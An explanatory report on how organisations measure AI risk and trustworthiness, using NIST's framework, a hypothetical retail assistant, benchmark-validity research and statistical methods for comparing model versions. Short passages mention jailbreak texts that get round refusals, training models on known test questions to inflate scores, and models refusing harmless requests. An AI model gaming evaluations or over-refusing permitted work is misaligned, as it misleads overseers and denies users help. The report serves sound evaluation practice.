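# How organisations measure AI risks and trustworthiness, and how they show that a system has improved

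## What is measured, and what a claim of improvement asserts

Measuring the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means gathering evidence about how it behaves and how its behaviour affects people. Developers gather this evidence before release, and the companies and public bodies that use the system gather more afterwards from failure counts, complaints and outside audits. They use the results to decide whether to release, restrict, repair or withdraw the system. Because suppliers update AI systems often, many of these decisions depend on whether the new version is better than the old one, and in what respect.

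Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector, so the text is general.

A hypothetical retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' written questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. The assistant is based on a language model, a program that generates text. It can look up accounts, grant refunds of up to $50 and pass conversations to staff. Version A is in service, and the developers have prepared an update, version B, which they say is better.

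### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The consequences can be good or bad, and harm can fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. NIST does not set a formula for combining the two, but a common choice is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss.

An example shows why both parts matter. Suppose version A gives a wrong delivery date in 2% of conversations, and each wrong date does the customer about $2 of harm. The expected loss is 0.02 × $2, or 4 cents a conversation. Version B halves the rate to 1%, but in one conversation in 10,000 it reveals another customer's home address, a harm that the retailer values at $500. B's expected loss is 0.01 × $2 + 0.0001 × $500, or 7 cents, so it carries 75% more risk than A despite making about half as many errors. This result also depends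 on the retailer's judgement that the harm is worth $500. At $200, the two versions would have the same expected loss.

Risk concerns events, and trustworthiness characteristics are the properties of a system that make bad events less likely and so justify relying on it. The framework lists seven of these characteristics. Its chapter on them, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explains each one but leaves the choice of metrics (rules that turn observations into numbers) and thresholds to human judgement. The examples in the right-hand column are therefore illustrations, and another retailer could justify different ones.

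| Characteristic | Meaning, in short | A measurable example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It does the job intended for it, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions | Share of answers that agree with the retailer's written policy |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Share of reports of an overheating battery in which it tells the customer to stop using the product |
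| Secure and resilient | It resists attacks, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events | Share of staged attacks that obtain a refund nobody is owed |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and can seek redress | Share of refused refunds for which staff can find the version, the policy text and the manager responsible |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means for them | Share of refused customers who can correctly state the reason |
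| Privacy-enhanced | It safeguards people's identity and their control over information about themselves | Conversations per 100,000 in which it reveals another customer's data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It does not discriminate or make existing disparities worse | Gap in correct answers between customers who write in English and in Spanish |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, because a system that fails at its task is of little use, however private or well documented it is. The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, which can affect decisions about fairness. Measurement can show that such a trade-off exists and how much of one characteristic is lost as another improves. How to resolve it depends on the values at stake, and NIST asks only that organisations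 do so openly and justifiably.

NIST adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". On that view, an average of seven scores is a poor summary, because a high score for transparency would offset a low one for security. It also means that a manager learns very little from the claim that "version B is more trustworthy" until someone names the characteristic and the metric.

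### The Measure function

NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers setting policies and responsibilities. Map covers describing the setting in which a system will work and identifying the risks there. Measure covers assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers acting on them, including deciding whether development or deployment should go ahead. NIST wants organisations to test systems before deployment and regularly in operation, to state the uncertainty of the results, and to use independent review to guard against internal bias and conflicts of interest. It calls this testing TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation).

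Measure has four parts. An organisation first picks its methods and metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records any risk that it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1). It then evaluates the system for each trustworthiness characteristic (Measure 2) and sets up ways to track risks over time, including those for which no metric exists yet (Measure 3). Finally, it checks how good its measurements are (Measure 4).

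NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. Organisations can oversimplify a metric or game it, and a metric can miss differences between the groups a system affects. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in operation. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low.

Under Measure 4.1, an organisation should tie its measurement methods to the deployment context, meaning the users, tasks, setting and safeguards involved in the system's actual use. It should also consult domain experts and end users about those methods, and document the approach. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, explains that testers may find it hard to judge a system's effects in a setting where they do not work, and that the people who use it or live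 with its decisions can often describe those effects best. NIST suggests asking them in conditions where they can voice doubts freely, having specialists design the questions so that interviewers do not steer the answers, and comparing what users report with the system's internal measurements. At the retailer, staff who take over failed conversations might explain that the log counts a conversation as "resolved" when the customer has given up, which extra logging would not have revealed.

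Under Measure 4.2, which covers results rather than methods, domain experts and others who work with the system review the measurements and help judge whether the system is performing consistently as intended. NIST envisions comparing the measurements with operating limits that the organisation set beforehand for safety, privacy, fairness and other aspects of trustworthiness. It also suggests collecting favourable feedback as well as complaints, asking users how much they trust the output, and counting overrides, which at the retailer would be cases where staff reverse the assistant's decision.

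Under Measure 4.3, the organisation is to identify and document "measurable performance improvements or declines", based on consultations with the people involved, including affected communities, and on field data (observations of the system in real use). Declines must be documented too, so a record of improvements alone does not meet the measure. A higher laboratory score is also not enough, because the measure specifies consultations and field data as the evidence.

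NIST suggests six actions for 4.3, each in a sentence or less. The first is to set quantitative baselines for the trustworthiness characteristics. A baseline is the recorded earlier value, or the comparison system, against which an organisation judges a change. The retailer would score version A with the same questions and marking rules that it will use for B, and would do so before A is gone, because it couldn't easily get the scores afterwards.

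NIST next asks organisations to "delimit and characterize baseline operation values and states", which means establishing a system's normal range of results rather than a single figure. Suppose staff check 200 of version A's conversations each week, and over twelve weeks the share it handles correctly varies between 77% and 84%. If version B scores 83% in its first week, that result is within A's normal range and does not by itself show an improvement. The retailer would also want a separate range for a different "state", such as the weeks before Christmas, when the assistant may face a different mix of questions.

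Qualitative evidence supplements the numbers. Interviews, open comments and close reading of single conversations can reveal failures that nobody thought to count, such as customers giving up. These methods don't show how common such a failure is, so it often makes sense to find the problem in an interview and then write a metric for it. NIST also wants organisations to keep monitoring the measurements to identify adjustments the system may need.

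The two remaining actions deal with updates. NIST asks for a sensitivity analysis that characterises the "actual and expected variance in performance" after an update, and for a record of the resulting decisions and the expected influence on performance and risk. NIST gives no procedure, but a sensitivity analysis generally varies the inputs or assumptions and observes how far the result moves. The retailer's developers might write down in advance that B should answer refund questions better by about ten percentage points and leave delivery questions unchanged. After the update they would run the test again with the questions reworded, misspelt and translated into Spanish. If refund answers improved in tidy English but got worse in misspelt English, the average alone would not show this. Writing the expectation down first matters because a team with dozens of metrics can nearly always find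 one that went up.

NIST describes the framework as voluntary and does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. Its main web page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives the release date as January 26, 2023 and carries a notice that a revision is under way. According to a longer notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the online copy of the framework's opening pages, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Measure 4.1 to 4.3 mention none of these by name, though a revision could still reword or renumber them. NIST is to revise the Playbook after it finishes the framework. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on September 30, 2026, now uses "super intelligence" for the whole field but still calls the framework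 the AI Risk Management Framework.

### Designing an evaluation: the TEVV-Athlon draft

The framework gives an organisation a list of outcomes but little guidance on how to build a test that would deliver them. NIST has started to address this with a draft method, AI 200-2, which NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, with comments due by October 6. An organisation works through four stages to build its own assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon", rather than using a standard set of tests. In this assessment, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

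*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes four stages. The organisation first states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them ("articulate and organize"). It then decides what to measure and how ("define and construct"), runs the tests ("apply and measure"), and interprets the results so that they can support a decision ("synthesize and interrogate").

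For the retailer, the objective might be to learn whether B can handle refunds without supervision. The concepts would then include applying the refund policy correctly and resisting fraud. On a plain reading of NIST's terms, one Event could be an afternoon when staff pose as difficult customers, and one Tool could be a program that compares each refund with the policy. Afterwards, managers would ask what they could conclude from the data about unsupervised refunds, and what the staff had not tried.

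Most of the value here comes from setting the objective before choosing a test. A team that starts with whatever test is available tends to adopt what that test measures as its objective. Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, reports that the draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI this happens when developers tune a system to a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and the score rises but real-world performance does not. By his account, NIST's remedy is to use several complementary kinds of evaluation and to include testing in real conditions. Marks also recommends that managers ask what the evaluation behind any result left untested, a question that is especially relevant to reports from vendors.

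### Four questions about version B

The retailer's developers put the same 500 written questions to both versions, and staff mark the answers against company policy. Version A answers 400 correctly (80%) and version B 420 (84%). The whole gain comes from the 200 questions about refunds, where A gets 140 right and B 160. Each version answers 260 of the other 300 questions correctly. The retailer then switches all its customers to B. Over the next four weeks, complaints fall from 30 to 24 per 1,000 conversations, on about 10,000 conversations a week. The developers tell management that the new model has made the assistant more reliable.

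That sentence makes four assertions at once, and each can be false while the others are true.

*Was the right property measured?* The developers call the assistant "reliable", but they tested only whether single answers were correct on one occasion. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. An assistant could pass their test and still lose track of a conversation by the fifth message. The complaint rate leaves out people who were badly served but did not complain. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports the meaning that people give to a score.

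*Is the change larger than chance?* B's lead is 20 answers out of 500. A different 500 questions would have given a different lead. The same 500 might too if they were asked again on another day, because a language model can answer the same question in more than one way. The staff who mark the answers may also disagree with each other, or with their own marks from a week earlier. Before anyone tries to explain the lead, somebody has to show that it is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

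*Did the credited change cause it?* The developers credit the new model, but update B also gave the assistant a clearer refund policy to consult, and the gain appeared on refund questions. Version A might have done as well with the same document. Complaints might also have fallen without the update, because in the week of the switch the retailer began sending billing disputes, its angriest conversations, straight to staff. Measure 4.3 is least useful on this question. None of its six suggested actions includes a comparison group, such as customers who stay on version A during the same four weeks.

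*Does it hold in use?* The 500 questions came from last year's emails, most of which were clearly written and about one thing. Customers in the chat window type on their phones, ask about two orders at once and argue with the answer. The four weeks after the switch had no holiday rush or new products. A real gain on the test can shrink or vanish when chats are messier, demand is higher or products are new. It can also fade later as customers, products and policies change, so organisations keep monitoring after release.

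## From trustworthiness to a number

The retailer's developers called version B more reliable, but they had measured the share of 500 written questions that it answered correctly. A number for reliability depends on how people define the word and what they then decide to count, because no instrument can measure it directly as a thermometer measures temperature. Social scientists have the same difficulty with intelligence, democracy and social class, and they address it with a body of methods called measurement theory.

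In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these methods to computer systems. They call the abstract property that someone wants to measure a construct, and they argue that many harms that researchers call unfairness come from a mismatch between the construct and what developers measured instead. One of their examples is a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of US models that select patients with complex illnesses for extra care. This care should go to the patients with the greatest needs. Because needs are hard to observe, many of the models predict what a patient's care will cost. But cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black.

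### Concept, definition, metric, score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, the whole loose range of meanings that people give a word. The second is the "systematized concept", an explicit definition selected from that range, which ties the word to things an observer could notice. This definition guides the choice of instruments, the third level, which include metrics, marking guidelines and scoring rules. Using the instruments on data produces the fourth level, measurements, such as scores.

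Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then lists patterns that make text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The metric is the total number of times these patterns occur in an output. The evaluator must also decide who counts them. Sociolinguists know the patterns best, members of the groups may recognise insults that others miss, and crowdworkers cost least but need more training. Each of these choices can change the score even when the AI system stays the same.

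The retailer might define reliability as getting through a whole refund conversation without contradicting the refund policy. The metric could be the share of a random sample of chats in which staff find no contradiction. This can give a very different impression of the assistant from the share of single answers that are correct. Suppose that each answer is correct 97% of the time, that a chat contains eight answers, and that errors occur independently. The share of chats without an error is then 0.97⁸, or 78%. If an update raises the accuracy of single answers by one point, to 98%, the share of chats without an error rises by seven points, to 85%. Asking customers whether they trust the assistant would measure something else, since people can trust a system that does not deserve it.

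Choosing a definition can also mean choosing between values, and fairness is the best-known example. US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Imagine a similar tool and two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 future reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second. In each group, the tool labels 70% of the future reoffenders "high risk", and 70% of the people with that label go on to reoffend. The label is therefore equally reliable in both groups, which is how COMPAS's maker defined fairness when defending it. But among people who will not reoffend, the tool labels 30% of the first group "high risk" (150 of 500) and only 7.5% of the second (60 of 800). COMPAS's critics objected to a gap of this kind between Black and white defendants. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both definitions. Jacobs and Wallach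 see this as a dispute about values, hidden behind mathematics from the people it affects most. An organisation that reports "fairness improved" therefore has to say which definition it used.

Teams often go straight from the word to a test without defining it. Writing a definition is hard, as *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) explains, because people must spell out what they had understood only implicitly and find criteria for borderline cases. Using the same test everywhere does not remove the need for a definition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that repeating a procedure in a new setting does not guarantee a valid measurement there. If the retailer's Spanish-speaking customers mostly ask about customs charges, and none of the 500 questions cover them, a faithful translation of the test would still be a poor measure of how well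 the assistant serves those customers.

### How a score can rise while the property stays the same

A measure can be more or less valid, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for validity. Two are whether the scores look plausible and whether they support accepted hypotheses about the construct. The other five are more useful for judging a claim of improvement, because each suggests a different way the claim could be wrong.

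Content validity is the extent to which a measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else. COMPAS's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. If a city's police made fewer arrests, measured reoffending would fall even if people committed as many crimes as before. The retailer's test has a similar gap because it contains no long chats.

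Different measurements of the same construct should also agree, which is called convergent validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks because of technical problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Among benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the rankings from two benchmarks with the same label often had a near-zero or negative correlation. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on one refusal benchmark and see no gain on another. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately. Agreement can also mislead, since COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, and all of them would share the same fault.

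A measurement has discriminant validity if it does not inadvertently track a construct other than the one it is meant to measure. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman who both go to the gym is strong, when the passage doesn't say. A biased model may pick the man, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. When Desai and colleagues compared rankings, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data at that level) of 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company could announce less bias when its model had only become better at reasoning. Some other safety scores also track general capability. The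 format of a test matters too. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept did.

A valid score should help forecast related outcomes outside the test, a property called predictive validity. In the health-care study, Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. The developers could have kept improving the cost predictions without getting better at finding the sickest patients. At the retailer, a good test score should go with fewer customers writing in again about the same problem. If B's score rises by four points and repeat contacts stay level across several updates, the managers have reason to doubt the test.

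Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Many US school districts scored teachers by the change in their pupils' test results, and some used the scores in deciding which teachers to keep. According to Jacobs and Wallach, this encouraged teachers to "teach to the test" instead of covering a broader curriculum. The scores can then rise because teachers are being measured, while pupils learn less of what the test leaves out.

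### What two reviews of benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how carefully developers of language-model benchmarks attend to validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. The experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and about what its developers claimed.

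About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their questions from easily available data. Using such data can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators contains numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles numbers that make the arithmetic harder. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

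These percentages depend on judgement. Two people reviewed a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Still, figures as low as 16% would remain low even with a good deal of disagreement between reviewers.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 (81%) test only known risks that the developers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 search for new forms of anticipated risks. Five deal with problems that are well understood in other fields but rarely tested as safety problems, such as differences between the training data and the data a system receives in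 use. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. A rising score on most of these benchmarks therefore means fewer failures of kinds that people had already thought of.

The scoring is also coarse. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, so a rude remark and instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Most (68%) test a single exchange rather than a conversation. Yu and colleagues analysed benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, by about the 160th benchmark, then continued to 210 as a check. The sample is therefore not random, and they describe their exact counts as indications of a trend.

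### Likelihood times severity

Yu and colleagues follow the usual rule in engineering, the same multiplication as in the earlier comparison of wrong delivery dates with a leaked address:

risk = likelihood × severity

The multiplication makes sense only if severity is on a scale where 4 is twice as bad as 2, and a ranking from "minor" to "critical" only puts the levels in order. For their own test on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues started with a clinical scale of 0 to 3 and asked experts to weight its levels. The resulting weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level counts ten times as much as the lowest harmful level, rather than three times as much as on the original scale.

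Likelihood has two parts: how often people make a certain kind of request, and how often the system then fails. A benchmark estimates only the second. For harmful requests, the usual metric is the refusal rate, the share that a model declines. Yu and colleagues combine it with an estimate of the first part:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million logged conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. For self-harm, the refusal rate is 0.978, so the model fails on 0.022 of such requests. Multiplying this by a prevalence of 0.0005 gives 0.000011,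 or about one harmful answer in 100,000 requests of all kinds.

| Category | Refusal rate as printed | Prevalence | Result as printed | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

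Two of the printed results do not follow from the formula. The printed rates give about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and about 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content, the reverse of the printed order. The two rows were almost certainly mixed up. The paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, which give 1.15 × 10⁻² and 1.2 × 10⁻³, the two printed results with their labels exchanged. On either set of rates, sexual content is the more frequent failure, by a factor of six to ten. The discrepancy does not affect Yu and colleagues' main argument that refusal rates between 0.8 and 1 can correspond to frequencies that differ several hundredfold.

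The frequencies deserve less confidence. The prevalences are the shares of content that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged among users of an anonymous service advertised on Reddit, and *WildChat* warns that anonymity may have attracted more toxic use. The same tool flagged sexual content in 5.93% of *WildChat* but only 0.08% of ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. With ShareGPT's figure, the estimate for sexual content would drop from about 900 per 100,000 requests to 12. OpenAI's tool also missed toxic messages, which makes the estimates too low. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged many messages that OpenAI's had passed, and manual checks showed that most of those were toxic.

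The formula also assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's prompts. Some *WildChat* users pasted in "jailbreaks", texts from the internet designed to get round a model's refusals. The seven most common produced flagged answers between 16% and 71% of the time. These rates are for OpenAI's models, not Claude 3 Haiku, but the range shows how much failure rates can depend on the wording of a request.

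*AIR-Bench 2024* also treats the model as if it were the whole product, with no human checks or filters around it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on an updated version, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got perfect scores because a moderation filter blocked every prompt before it reached them. The scores therefore don't measure the models themselves, and a customer who used the same models without the filter could not rely on those scores. Putting a refusal rate of 1 into the formula also gives an estimated frequency of exactly zero for every category, which no finite set of prompts can establish.

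The formula also doesn't penalise refusing legitimate requests. *AIR-Bench 2024* acknowledges that refusing everything may not be ideal, although a model that did so would get the top score. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which measure whether a model turns down harmless requests. A higher refusal rate on its own may mean only that the model has become more cautious.

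Finally, the result is a frequency, which has to be multiplied by severity to give a risk. Yu and colleagues show how this could work for copyright claims against a medium-sized service with 3.6 million queries a year. They take a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% and assume that 1% of queries are relevant attacks and that 0.2% of failures lead to a legal claim, which costs $31,591 on average. Multiplying these gives roughly $14,000 a year, which they report as "about $10⁴" because several of the factors are guesses. In their high-severity case, where a claim costs $2.9 million, the same failure rate gives more than $1 million a year. Better knowledge of the damages would change this estimate far more than halving the failure rate would.

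### Goodhart's law, and what an imperfect metric can support

A valid metric can stop being valid once people start working to improve it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended the point to all measures. A benchmark score is informative while it correlates with the property it is meant to measure, and optimising the score can weaken that correlation.

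*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four forms of the effect, from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and all four could occur at the retailer. If the developers build ten candidate updates and release the one with the highest score, they have partly selected for luck (the regressional form). Stricter refund checks may stop mostly fraud at first, but eliminating fraud would mean refusing refunds to honest customers (the extremal form). Longer answers may have correlated with customer satisfaction only because simple problems allow a full explanation, in which case making every answer longer won't make customers more satisfied (the causal form). A supplier who knows the 500 questions can train the model on them (the adversarial form).

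Much of this happens without any cheating. A team that tests every draft on the same benchmark and keeps what scores well gradually fits its system to that benchmark, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls adaptive overfitting. When another AI model marks the answers, training can also fit the system to that model's biases, such as a bias towards longer answers. Results on new questions can suggest that this has happened, but they usually have other possible explanations. The average safety score of 14 models was 0.06 lower on *AIR-BENCH Live*'s rewritten English prompts than on the 2024 prompts, and Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Developers may have tuned their models to the older style of prompt, but the new prompts may also be harder, because half of them open with an appeal to authority.

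One reply to these criticisms is that current tests are flawed but more or less work, and everybody uses them. Wallach and colleagues answer that "more or less" is no longer enough when companies are putting AI systems into so many real settings. A better version of the reply is that an imperfect metric can support a narrow claim if people state the claim and keep to it. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They do so even though models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. They find weaker support for using the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

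How valid a metric needs to be depends on the decision it informs. The retailer's 500 questions are good enough for choosing which of two drafts to work on next, because a mistake would waste only a few days. Before letting version B grant refunds without supervision, the retailer would need evidence about long chats, fraud and the customers the questions leave out. So far, the developers can say that B's answers agreed with company policy more often than A's on one set of single questions from last year's emails.

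## Telling a real change from chance and scoring error

After the doubts about its first test, the retailer builds another. Each of the 500 cases is now a whole conversation in which a member of staff plays a customer, with a problem taken from a random sample of recent chats. Markers check everything the assistant writes against company policy, and a case fails if anything contradicts it. Version A fails 40 cases (8%), and Version B fails 25 of the same 500 (5%). This test measures something closer to what the retailer means by reliability, but the fall of three percentage points could still be due to chance or marking errors.

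### Comparing the versions case by case

The standard error measures how far a result typically moves from one sample to the next. For a failure rate p on n cases it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.2 points for version A and 1.0 for B. If the versions had been tested on separate sets of cases, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.56 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it would run from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. That range includes zero, so the retailer could not rule out that B is no better than A.

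But the two versions faced the same cases, so the retailer can compare them one case at a time.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 455 | 5 | 460 |
| A fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 475 | 25 | 500 |

Each fixed case is scored as +1, each newly broken case as −1 and every other case as 0. The average is (20 − 5)/500, which is again 3 points, but its standard error is only 0.99 points and the interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.9. The first calculation used the same conversations but had to allow for the possibility that A happened to get harder customers than B, which can't happen when both are tested on identical cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this paired comparison for language models and described the extra precision as "free". Pairing adds precision whenever the two systems tend to get the same questions wrong.

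McNemar's test supports the same conclusion using only the 25 cases on which the versions disagree. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split of 20 to 5 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004).

The fall of 15 failures is a net figure, so someone should read the five conversations that A handled correctly and B did not. These five failures may be more serious than the ones B fixed. By the retailer's valuation, one leaked address would outweigh 20 wrong delivery dates. The five may also share a cause, such as trouble with messages in Spanish.

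Some of the five new failures may be due to chance and would not recur on another run. Staff could repeat each case ten times with both versions. A conversation that B fails nine times out of ten and A never fails is a real decline, while one that both fail occasionally probably isn't. The retailer should also repeat the 20 repaired cases, because rechecking only the new failures would bias the result in B's favour.

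All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but test questions often come in groups. Miller found that allowing for the groups in DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, tripled the standard error. If the retailer had written its 500 cases as ten variants of each of 50 situations, and all 20 repairs came from two of those situations, B would have improved in two situations rather than 20.

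### From these 500 cases to similar ones

An interval is hard to interpret unless evaluators state which quantity it is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test.

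Accuracy on a fixed set of questions is uncertain only because the system may answer differently on another run, and enough repeated runs reduce that error almost to nothing. An estimate of generalised accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider range of questions the test is drawn from, also depends on which questions happened to get into the test, and repeated runs don't reduce that error. Miller works through an example in which difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds.

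The retailer cares mostly about future customers, so it wants generalised accuracy, which the intervals above estimate. These intervals apply only to customers like those in the sample. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* makes the general point that a tighter interval means less error on the benchmark's own kind of question but doesn't help show whether performance carries over to other formats or to real use.

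Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In a simple model of this type, system i answers question j correctly with probability pᵢⱼ, where

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ − δⱼ, with δⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. On the right, θᵢ is the system's capability and δⱼ is the question's difficulty. The last part is the assumption that difficulties follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². Statisticians call the model "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities (the capabilities) with random ones (the difficulties). Generalised accuracy is the average of p over the bell curve, including questions that nobody has written.

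Under this equation, a version with a capability of 3 passes a case of average difficulty 95.3% of the time and a case with a difficulty of 2 73.1% of the time. Raising the capability to 3.5 increases these rates to 97.1% and 81.8%. The same gain in capability adds 1.8 percentage points on the average case and 8.7 on the harder one, so the measured improvement depends heavily on how hard the test is.

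NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a closely related model from educational testing, called item response theory. CAISI (2026) combined the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks into a single scale, on which a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 800 ± 28 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27, so the gap is far larger than the uncertainty.

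For AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, GLMMs and plain averages gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy but different uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual method of averaging the scores and dividing their standard deviation by √n gave the widest intervals, averaging over several attempts at each question gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the usual method's intervals were much too wide because they allowed for variation in the choice of questions, even though the questions were fixed. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so the choice of quantity can change a verdict.

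The GLMM also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, either because people and models struggle with different things or because the labels are wrong. A set of the models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results varied in different ways. They varied more from one question to the next on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore do better to write new questions for "Penguins in a Table" and to repeat the existing ones for "Formal Fallacies".

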